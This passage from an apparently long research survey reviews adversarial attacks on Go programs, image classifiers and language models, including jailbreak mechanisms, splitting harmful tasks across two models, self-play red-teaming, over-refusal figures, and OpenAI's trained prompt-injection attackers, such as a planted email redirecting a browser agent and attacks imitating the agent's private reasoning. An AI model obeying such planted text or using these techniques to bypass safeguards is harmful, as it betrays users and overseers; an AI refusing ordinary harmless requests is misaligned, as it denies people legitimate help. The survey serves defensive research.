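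Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues suspect that the attack requires KataGo to search that part of the board enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. A trained attacker can apparently create this balance at 512 visits, but its win rate falls sharply above about 1,000.

Pelrine's attempt to copy one of the newer ring attacks allows a rough comparison of an attack with and without an added component. He failed more than 20 times against the December 2023 version, even when he built the right shapes. He succeeded at 512 visits when his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off and capture a valuable tail of stones. KataGo let him take the tail and then failed to save the ring. This is what one would expect if the second threat hid the first, but he succeeded only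 once, and he had also had a lot of practice by then.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added known positions after each attack was discovered. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training in rounds. In each round they trained KataGo, the defender, against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of the defender's games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. After nine rounds, the defender was slightly weaker than the original KataGo in normal games but still far above human level.

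With a moderate amount of search, the final defender could beat all the attackers from previous rounds, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. The double-oracle method counters forgetting in the same way, but training on old opponents does not prepare a defender for new ones.

To test this, the researchers trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered the ring. They never let it play the defenders from earlier rounds. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, although it had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

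The fresh attacker again built a ring, but this time it got the defender to include "bamboo joints" in it. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a narrow gap between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays on the other. The attacker surrounded the ring and then threatened to split a joint. The defender filled the gap, as it would in an ordinary game, which used up a liberty that the ring needed. The attacker captured the ring on the next move.

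In this attack, a reply that is usually correct becomes a mistake because the ring is short of liberties. The attack therefore looks more like a compound strategy than the original cyclic attack does. But the researchers did not try the same ring without bamboo joints, so the effect of adding them is unknown.

The extra rounds took a lot of computation, mainly to train the attackers. Tseng and colleagues measure computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a standard graphics processor running for a day. Training the nine defenders took 282 GPU-days, and training the nine attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Anyone who trains a defender against many different attacks will therefore use most of their computation to find those attacks.

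### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring regions. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. If so, a network that can relate distant points directly should do better on large groups.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network of that kind. It reached roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them. An attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. As the program grew stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

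Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness. The remaining possible causes are self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, and deep learning more generally. A much larger transformer might still do better.

The table shows results for the original KataGo and the three defences. The compute column gives the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the victim's training compute.

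| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | original ring | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | new ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | fresh attacker | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | ninth-round attacker | 42% | 26% |
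| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the first compute figure at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The last figure is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker had inherited 2,223 GPU-days of training from the original attacker. The attacker's additional training took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's.

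### One weakness or many?

Every attack in the table except the gift attack uses a ring. To a human player the ring attacks are all much the same, and anyone who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat the others. The attackers therefore mostly found new versions of one weakness rather than new combinations, and the defenders learned to handle the examples in their training without learning the general idea.

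The argument against static evaluation is the same either way, but defenders have more reason for hope if there is one weakness to understand than if new ones keep appearing.

The attacks may also be alike partly because of how Tseng and colleagues trained the attackers. Most started from an earlier attacker that already built rings. Only two started from the stage before rings appeared, and one of these found the gift attack while the other found the ring with bamboo joints. Two runs are too few to estimate how many other weaknesses exist. Training also does little to push an attacker toward a second weakness while the first still works, and Wang and colleagues found the ring only after they had blocked the pass attack.

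A weakness can be present for a long time before an attacker uses it. The gift attacker did badly against other versions of KataGo. This could mean that the weakness was recent or that the attacker had adapted too closely to one version. Wu favours the second explanation. After the researchers told him of the attack, he examined older versions and found that they misjudged the same positions.

### What defence costs the attacker

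The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it could search. The original attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days and won 72% of games against undefended KataGo at 10 million visits. The fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits, but training it and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days in all.

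The protection was much weaker when the defender searched little. After 500 GPU-days of training, the fresh attacker won more than 60% of games against a defender using 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended program.

The compute needed to train a stronger attack is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a defender is safe just because an attacker has stopped improving.

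The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger KataGo networks that began to appear that same month.

### Training against a population

If self-play leaves weaknesses because the program plays too few kinds of opponent, a more varied set of opponents should help. AlphaStar's league used this idea, but it also had many other features, so the effect of variety is hard to isolate. Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler version by training one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, and then training new attackers against that agent.

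One of their two games was the laser-tag game that Lanctot and colleagues had used. Agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to attackers with fewer than 15 million steps of training on average. When the agent had trained against 80 opponents, attackers still got ahead of it but needed almost twice as many steps. This defence took 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps, because every opponent needed as much training as the agent.

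In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's behaviour. Training against just two opponents made the second player much harder to exploit, and adding more brought no clear benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a handful. It is unclear how many opponents a Go program would need.

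Their preparation for this experiment produced a possible compound strategy. At first, attackers in Simple Push did no better than ordinary opponents. The researchers then let the players send each other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on movement or reward, so a perfect player would ignore them, but attackers that could send them earned almost twice as much reward as ordinary opponents. Since the attackers had failed when they could only move, and symbols could achieve nothing by themselves, this suggests that they succeeded by combining the two.

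However, the victims in the two versions had also trained separately, and those with the channel had more to learn, so they may simply have been worse players. A better test, based on Gleave and colleagues' blinded runner, would be to take a victim trained with the channel and replace the attacker's symbols with a fixed one.

### Evenly matched players, unequal weaknesses

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) compared how two programs did against each other with how they did against trained attackers, in a card game where players' hands are hidden. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves directly from a neural network. Rubin's program looks ahead by guessing the opponent's hidden cards many times and choosing the plan for its turn that does best on average across those guesses.

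Rubin froze each program and trained an attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of games, close to the 90.4% that earlier researchers had reported. The attacker trained against Rubin's program with 16 guesses per decision won 61.9%. The two programs had seemed evenly matched in direct games, where Rubin's program won 50.5%, but ByteRL lost to its trained attacker 28 percentage points more often.

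They were less evenly matched than this suggests. In the direct games, Rubin's program made 64 guesses and did not know the opponent's deck. In the attack tests, it made only 16 guesses but knew exactly which cards the deck contained, so Rubin warns against comparing the two sets of results. The program won 59.6% of direct games when it knew the deck, so the version under attack may have been a somewhat better player than ByteRL.

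More search did not always help either. Rubin's program lost 61.9% of games to its trained attacker with 16 guesses and 69.3% with 64. Rubin does not describe the attackers' tactics, so these results are evidence of how exploitable the program was, but they don't show whether the attackers combined tactics.

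## Experiments that combine attacks on image classifiers and language models

Nobody has measured how well each part of the Go attacks works alone. This is easier to do with an image classifier, because researchers can rotate a picture, add noise to it, or do both, and count the classifier's mistakes in each case. They usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

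People chose the components in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence about whether trained attackers surprise their designers. They are better evidence about whether combined attacks achieve more than their parts.

### Why one classifier struggles with two kinds of attack

The adversarial-training formula given earlier uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by a small amount. An $\ell_1$ limit instead restricts the total size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some tasks no classifier can withstand both kinds of attack.

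The proof uses an artificial task in which the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals $y$. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.02. Each is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the correct label about 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 reverses the evidence from all the weak features but cannot flip $x_0$. An attacker with a total allowance of 2 can flip $x_0$, but would need a total of 400 to reverse the weak features. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ is therefore vulnerable to $\ell_1$ noise, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ noise. The theorem states that no classifier $f$ can avoid this problem:

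$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are the error rates under the two attacks. An average error of 50% is no better than giving the same answer every time. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for $\ell_\infty$ noise paired with small rotations and shifts.

The trade-off is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise had 71.0% accuracy against that noise. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ noise for each image. Another classifier, trained on whichever attack did more damage to each training image, reached 61.1% in the same test. Without a trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested only on $\ell_1$ noise.

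Training on several attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training on three kinds of noise gave a classifier gradients that misdirected the attacks used in its training. Attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

### Blending two attacks under one limit

Tramèr and Boneh then tested attacks that mix two kinds of change. A blended attack uses a share $\beta$ of one attack's allowance and $1-\beta$ of the other's, for example half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise, so it cannot succeed just by using both allowances in full. They had trained the classifiers against both attacks, but only one at a time.

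| Images | Attacks | Accuracy against either attack | Accuracy against the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ noise; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise; $\ell_1$ noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The third column counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands both attacks when the attacker tries them separately. This gives a baseline for an interaction effect without assuming how the successes overlap. Blending noise with rotation raised the error rate from 16.2% to 37.4% on MNIST and from 34.3% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10. The single attacks also had many tries, since the noise attack restarted 20 or 40 times per image and the rotation attack tried all the small rotations and shifts.

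This is some of the best evidence that compound strategies exist outside games. Like defence D2 in the worked example, the classifiers had learned to resist each component but not the combination.

Mixing the two kinds of noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3.1 points more, which Tramèr and Boneh treat as no real gain, in line with their theory. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values, so half of a noise allowance does half the damage, and a blend cannot beat the better of the two pure attacks. Rotation in the artificial task instead moves the strong feature to one of several positions. An attacker limited to half of those positions may still find one almost as harmful as the worst of the full set. The attacker can then get most of the benefit of rotation and still have half the noise allowance left.

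### Searching for sequences of attack algorithms

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) automated the search for combinations. Their composite attack runs several attack algorithms in sequence, each starting from the altered image the previous one produced. If the accumulated change exceeds the overall limit, the procedure scales it back. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, chooses the algorithms, their order and their settings.

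With six noise algorithms, a "do nothing" option, eight strengths and eight durations, there are $(8\times8\times7)^3$, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three. The best of 100 random sequences reduced one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 52.09%, while the best single algorithm reduced it further, to 50.12%. The genetic algorithm found a sequence that reduced it to 49.18%, but used much more computation than the random search.

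The baseline is an ensemble, which runs several algorithms separately and keeps whichever result fools the classifier. It used the same number of gradient calculations as the sequence and left the classifier with 49.58% accuracy, so the interaction effect was only 0.4 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues observe that similar algorithms add little to each other. They all look for noise within the same limit, so running them in sequence mostly improves the search for one kind of change. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) also searches over the loss function that the attack tries to maximise and over ways of processing the defended network.

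A second experiment produced a far larger effect. It used two defended classifiers that tell birds from bicycles, and attacks that could change the picture substantially. Both classifiers kept nearly 100% accuracy against each kind of attack alone, but the composed attacks reduced their accuracy to around zero. Trying the single attacks in turn would have failed on almost every image, so nearly all of the combined success counts as an interaction effect.

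However, the experiment did not hold the total distortion constant. One sequence the search found for this type of attack applied artificial fog twice before adding noise. Applying fog twice might have done much of the damage alone, just as doubling the dose of one drug could outperform a mixture in the pharmacology example. Repeating each component by itself would show how much of the effect came from combining different ones.

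### Combining changes of colour, contrast and angle

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, also call their method a "composite adversarial attack", but it combines kinds of image change instead of algorithms. The attack can alter an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, and in some tests add $\ell_\infty$ noise. It adjusts the amount of each change in small steps that increase the classifier's error, and searches for the most damaging order in which to apply the changes.

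One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to withstand noise, labelled 87.0% of unaltered images correctly. These were its robust accuracies:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Saturation | 84.8% |
| Contrast | 79.9% |
| Rotation | 79.5% |
| Brightness | 77.0% |
| Hue | 70.8% |
| All five combined | 21.3% |

Attack success rates make it easier to test for an interaction. Hsiung and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Against this classifier, the five single attacks succeeded on between 2.6% and 19.3% of those images. Trying all five in turn would succeed on at most 51.3%, and only if each attack succeeded on different images. The combined attack succeeded on 75.5%, which is 24 points above that maximum.

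The next table shows the same calculation for other classifiers and adds the baseline for independent attacks. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Classifier's training | In turn, if independent | In turn, highest possible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 26.1% | 28.7% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | on noise | 42.3% | 51.3% | 75.5% |
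| CIFAR-10 | on combinations | 14.4% | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| SVHN | on noise | 33.2% | 38.2% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 53.3% | 66.8% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet | on noise | 65.8% | 91.9% | 85.6% |

The combination beats the highest possible baseline for every classifier except the noise-trained one on ImageNet. The result for that classifier is inconclusive because the single attacks could together have succeeded on 91.9% of the images. An interaction is still likely, since different attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Tramèr and Boneh found that, on most images, their classifiers withstood either every kind of attack or none.

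Each component kept its full range in these combinations, so a combined attack could change an image more than any single attack. This larger change may explain some of the interaction effect. Tramèr and Boneh controlled the amount of change by making the components share one limit. The combined attack could also try its components in up to five orders. This should matter less, because each single attack adjusts only one number, so extra tries would probably find few new failures.

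The order of the changes clearly affected the success rate. Against the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the five changes succeeded on 63.8% of images in random order and 75.5% in an optimised order. Against the noise-trained ImageNet classifier, changing the contrast and then adding noise succeeded on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% for the reverse order. The reverse order may do worse because the noise is fitted to the exact pixel values, which the later contrast change disturbs. A tester who tried each pair in only one order could therefore underestimate the risk.

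### Training on combinations

Hsiung and colleagues also used their attack for defence, by training the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier further on images altered by all six kinds of change. Its accuracy against the five-part combination rose from 21.3% to 66.0%. Against all six parts, including noise, its accuracy rose from 3.7% to 18.8%, so it still misclassified most of the images.

Training on stronger attacks made the classifier more robust. In a comparison using a larger network, a classifier trained on optimised combinations of changes reached 67.8% accuracy against the five-part combination, compared with 47.5% for one trained on images with random amounts of each change.

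This training removed most of the interaction effect on CIFAR-10, but the combined attack still succeeded on 19.8% of images, 4.5 points above the highest possible baseline.

Hsiung and colleagues describe the resulting classifiers as robust to any combination of the tested attacks, but their ImageNet results for pairs of attacks are more mixed. The table gives the success rate when the attacker makes one change and then adds noise.

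| First change | Classifier trained on noise | Classifier trained on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 64.2% |

Training on combinations helped against hue with noise, made almost no difference for rotation, and left the classifier more vulnerable to the other three pairs, probably because it had lost some of its resistance to noise. Its accuracy against noise alone was 25.2%, compared with 33.5% for the classifier trained only on noise. Tramèr and Boneh describe this kind of trade-off.

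### Changes that the training left out

The training included all six kinds of change, so these results do not show how the defence would handle a seventh. The noise-trained classifiers are a partial test of this, because they had not trained on attacks on colour, contrast or angle. On CIFAR-10, the five-part combination succeeded 75.5% of the time against the noise-trained classifier, compared with 53.6% against the one with ordinary training. Training against noise had apparently made the classifier more vulnerable to a combination of other attacks.

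Training on six kinds of change might generalise better than training on one. Researchers could check by training on five and testing on the sixth, both alone and combined with the others.

A ranking based on one kind of attack can also mislead. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) tested the top ten classifiers from a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ noise against combinations of attacks. It compared the resulting rankings with the ranking under AutoAttack, a standard set of four noise attacks, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.16 for the five-part combination and 0.38 for the six-part combination, which adds noise. Ten classifiers are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but a classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between the tests. One classifier had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and 4.88%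 under the six-part combination, while one trained on combinations had 41.92% and 21.70%.

Hsiung and colleagues therefore created a leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy against the six-part attack. When it launched, their own classifier, which they had trained on that attack, ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new ranking is a better guide to these combinations, but it could be as misleading about an attack with a different component as the old ranking was about changes of colour.

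### Combined techniques against language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* alters such a request so that the model answers anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work.

The first is *competing objectives*. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can create a situation where refusing conflicts with the first two goals. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Models learn general abilities from much broader data than safety training covers, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

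Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They report success on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated, and on all 32 requests in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the topic, whether or not it was accurate. These rates are for models from early 2023 and do not compare combinations with their components.

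A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to testing each component separately. It used a technique that disguises both the request and the answer. Wei and colleagues found that disguising the request mattered more than disguising the answer, but doing both was by far the most effective.

The two explanations suggest why techniques might reinforce each other. One technique could increase the pressure to answer while another puts the request in a form that safety training did not cover. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as poorly understood.

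Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that combining techniques increased the number of harm categories in which attacks succeeded from one to five, out of seven. However, they tested only one of the combined attack's three components alone, so their results cannot show an interaction effect.

### Two models that fail alone

The clearest test with language models combines two models instead of two techniques. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided each harmful task between two models. One had the skill to do the task but refused, while the other usually complied but lacked the skill.

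In 300 cases of a harmful programming task, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, succeeded in 2.0% of cases when it attempted the whole task at once. The two models together succeeded in 42.7%.

As a control, Jones and colleagues divided the task the same way but gave both parts to one model. Llama 2 70B then succeeded in 3.3% of cases and Claude 3 Opus in none, so dividing the task does not explain the result. Even if none of the single-model successes overlapped, together they would cover only 5.3% of cases. The remaining 37 points are an interaction effect, which the combination achieved without extra attempts.

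The size of the effect depended on the models. Mixtral 8x7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. That gain is small, and Mixtral's success rate alone already makes it hard to call safe by this test.

GPT-4 graded the programming results, and it may have been too generous to code that looked more professional. A second task provides a check, because Jones and colleagues graded its images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. In one set of 100 requests, the combination of two image models succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 2%. In the other two sets, the combination succeeded 54% and 14% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 12% and 4%, respectively.

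The more capable model contributed only harmless work, so its safeguards did not fail in the usual sense. Its developer could test it thoroughly, correctly find that it refuses harmful requests, and still miss what it makes possible when used with another company's model. A model released after the test can also create a new combination.

People designed the division of labour in these experiments, although in some tasks the weaker model generated the harmless subtasks itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker could go further and use reinforcement learning to train the weaker model to exploit the stronger one.

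## Language-model attackers and defenders trained against each other

People designed the combined attacks on language models described so far. Researchers have also applied the hide-and-seek method to text, so that a model finds the attacks itself. An attacker model writes a request, a defender model answers it, and a third model judges the answer. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender, rewarding the attacker for harmful answers and the defender for safe ones. The defender could win by refusing every request, much as the first hiders won by running away forever, so it also needs a reward for being useful.

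### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both sides with the same weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed, which is a plain request that may be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a better disguised harmful request, and a harmless one should become a request that looks suspicious but is still harmless.
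3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

Both roles reason privately before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards are the reverse, so it also gains reward by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

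A further reward, meant to keep the attacker's prompts valid, depends on whether the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. The attacker's instructions require it to stay on topic, but this reward doesn't depend on the topic, so it would not fall if the attacker turned every harmful seed into the same harmful request.

Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards separately for each role before updating the shared weights, because the two roles earn opposite rewards. They found this step critical. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of Llama without its safety training.

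### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender answers every request safely. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. If it answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

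The proof works because the defender always has a safe option. The worked example in the theory section had no such option, and its best single defence failed half the time. The guarantee covers only outputs the judge labels unsafe, and it doesn't imply that training will reach an equilibrium. KataGo also learned by self-play in a zero-sum game, yet it lost to an otherwise weak player trained to beat it.

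### Safety and usefulness

Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues also trained them on 30,000 answers that the original model had written to harmless prompts. The table shows their results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, the share of test requests that drew a harmful answer. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

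| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender alone, with added answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, with added answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

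The added answers restored the model's conversational quality but reduced the safety gain. The full method still roughly halved all three attack success rates. Llama improved more on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but it answered fewer disguised harmless requests (93.6%, down from 98.4%) and became worse at conversation.

Liu and colleagues also report safety improvements of up to 95%. Llama's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests fell by about that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. The model already refused most of those requests, so the WildJailbreak results are a better guide to how it handles attacks.

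With the added answers, training both roles beat training the defender alone by 13 points on WildJailbreak but had no advantage on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. For Llama, training both roles was slightly worse on both DAN and HarmBench. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, so the advantage was largest on a test that resembled the training data.

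The comparison also has a weak control. The defender trained alone appears to have seen only the plain seeds, while the defender trained against an attacker also saw rewritten ones and had 50% more training examples. The benefit could come from seeing disguised requests rather than from facing an attacker that adapts. Researchers could separate these explanations by saving the rewritten requests from one run and training a new defender on that fixed set.

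### Refusing too much, on both sides

Some training methods make a model safe but not very useful. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests. In their test of LLM-LAT, an existing defence, Llama refused almost every harmful request but answered only 0.4% of a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe.

The attacker can also refuse. Llama refused to write 25% of the attacks sampled during training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original Llama model's tendency to refuse too much, which can carry over to the attacker because it shares weights with the defender. Llama without its safety training refused 7%, and the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Training two separate models, as the AdvGame method does, avoids this sharing, but an attacker that started from Llama might still refuse.

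Training can also stall if the defender wins too easily, because the attacker then has no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker on a curriculum first, so that the defender does not dominate.

### Why a lone attacker repeats itself

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used one tactic, surrounding the request with detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. The attacker trained with a changing defender used its most common tactic in 29.8%.

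They summarise this spread as an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. If four tactics were equally common, the result would be 4. The lone attacker scored 1.9, and the co-trained attacker scored 4.6.

This is what the theory of best responses predicts, because one tactic is enough against a defender that never adapts.

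Varied attacks can also be found without a learning opponent. Samvelyan describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for diverse attack prompts, and reports that it helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Are the attacks new?

Liu and colleagues say that their attackers found "genuinely novel" strategies. Part of their evidence comes from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, the co-trained attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied than the lone attacker's but, in a separate comparison, only about 4% more varied than the untrained model's. Most of the 17.8% difference therefore seems to come from the lone attacker losing variety during training.

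An embedding also depends heavily on a prompt's subject. When Liu and colleagues mapped the attacks, the clusters they pointed out were grouped by subject, such as disinformation campaigns and nuclear weapons. Two prompts that use the same trick on different subjects could therefore be far apart, and a prompt that uses a new trick on an old subject could be close to earlier ones.

They also measured *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly:

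$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the words or word fragments in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on the co-trained attacker's prompts, compared with a baseline of 8.62. Liu and colleagues describe the baseline prompts in one place as the lone attacker's and in another as the untrained model's own. If they were the model's own, some of the gap is expected, because a model usually predicts its own text well.

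Odd wording can also raise perplexity, even when the strategy isn't new. One attacker received a harmless question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge and rewrote it to ask which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the Cambodian civil war.

Sorting the attacks into tactics can't establish novelty either, because GPT-4o had to give each attack exactly one label from a list of 35 tactics that earlier researchers had compiled. It would have given a new tactic an existing label and counted a combination of two tactics as one. The results are good evidence that the co-trained attacker used a wider range of known tactics, but they don't show whether it invented new tactics or combined known ones in new ways.

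A better test would let the classifier answer "none of these" and have experts examine the attacks that get that answer. To look for compound strategies, researchers would label every tactic in a prompt, remove one at a time, and try each version equally often against the same defender.

### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

AI companies also train attackers against their own products, and most public information about the results comes from the companies themselves. A major risk for an AI agent that browses the web is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them instead of the user's.

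OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against its Atlas browser agent. The attacker proposes text to plant, and a simulator returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce after reading it. The attacker can then revise the text several times before submitting it. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they do not see the agent's private reasoning.

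According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The company also says it saw strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It gives no success rates and does not list the strategies.

OpenAI's one demonstration is an email that makes the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user asked for. The outcome is alarming, but OpenAI also uses a malicious email that redirects an agent as its example of the ordinary threat, so readers cannot check the claim that the strategies are new. Even if the claim is true, it means only that the strategies were absent from OpenAI's tests and the reports it knew of, which is the weakest sense of "unanticipated".

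### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI attacker in much more detail. The paper contrasts this attacker with earlier work, including Google DeepMind's on Gemini, in which researchers either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

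In the prompt-injection tasks, GPT-Red can change only a small part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. Attacks that break the rules earn nothing. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so refusing to act doesn't help it.

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to withstand its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the defender's instructions. Later, it imitated the defender's private reasoning so that the defender would treat the planted text as something it had already worked out. This progression resembles the phases in hide-and-seek.

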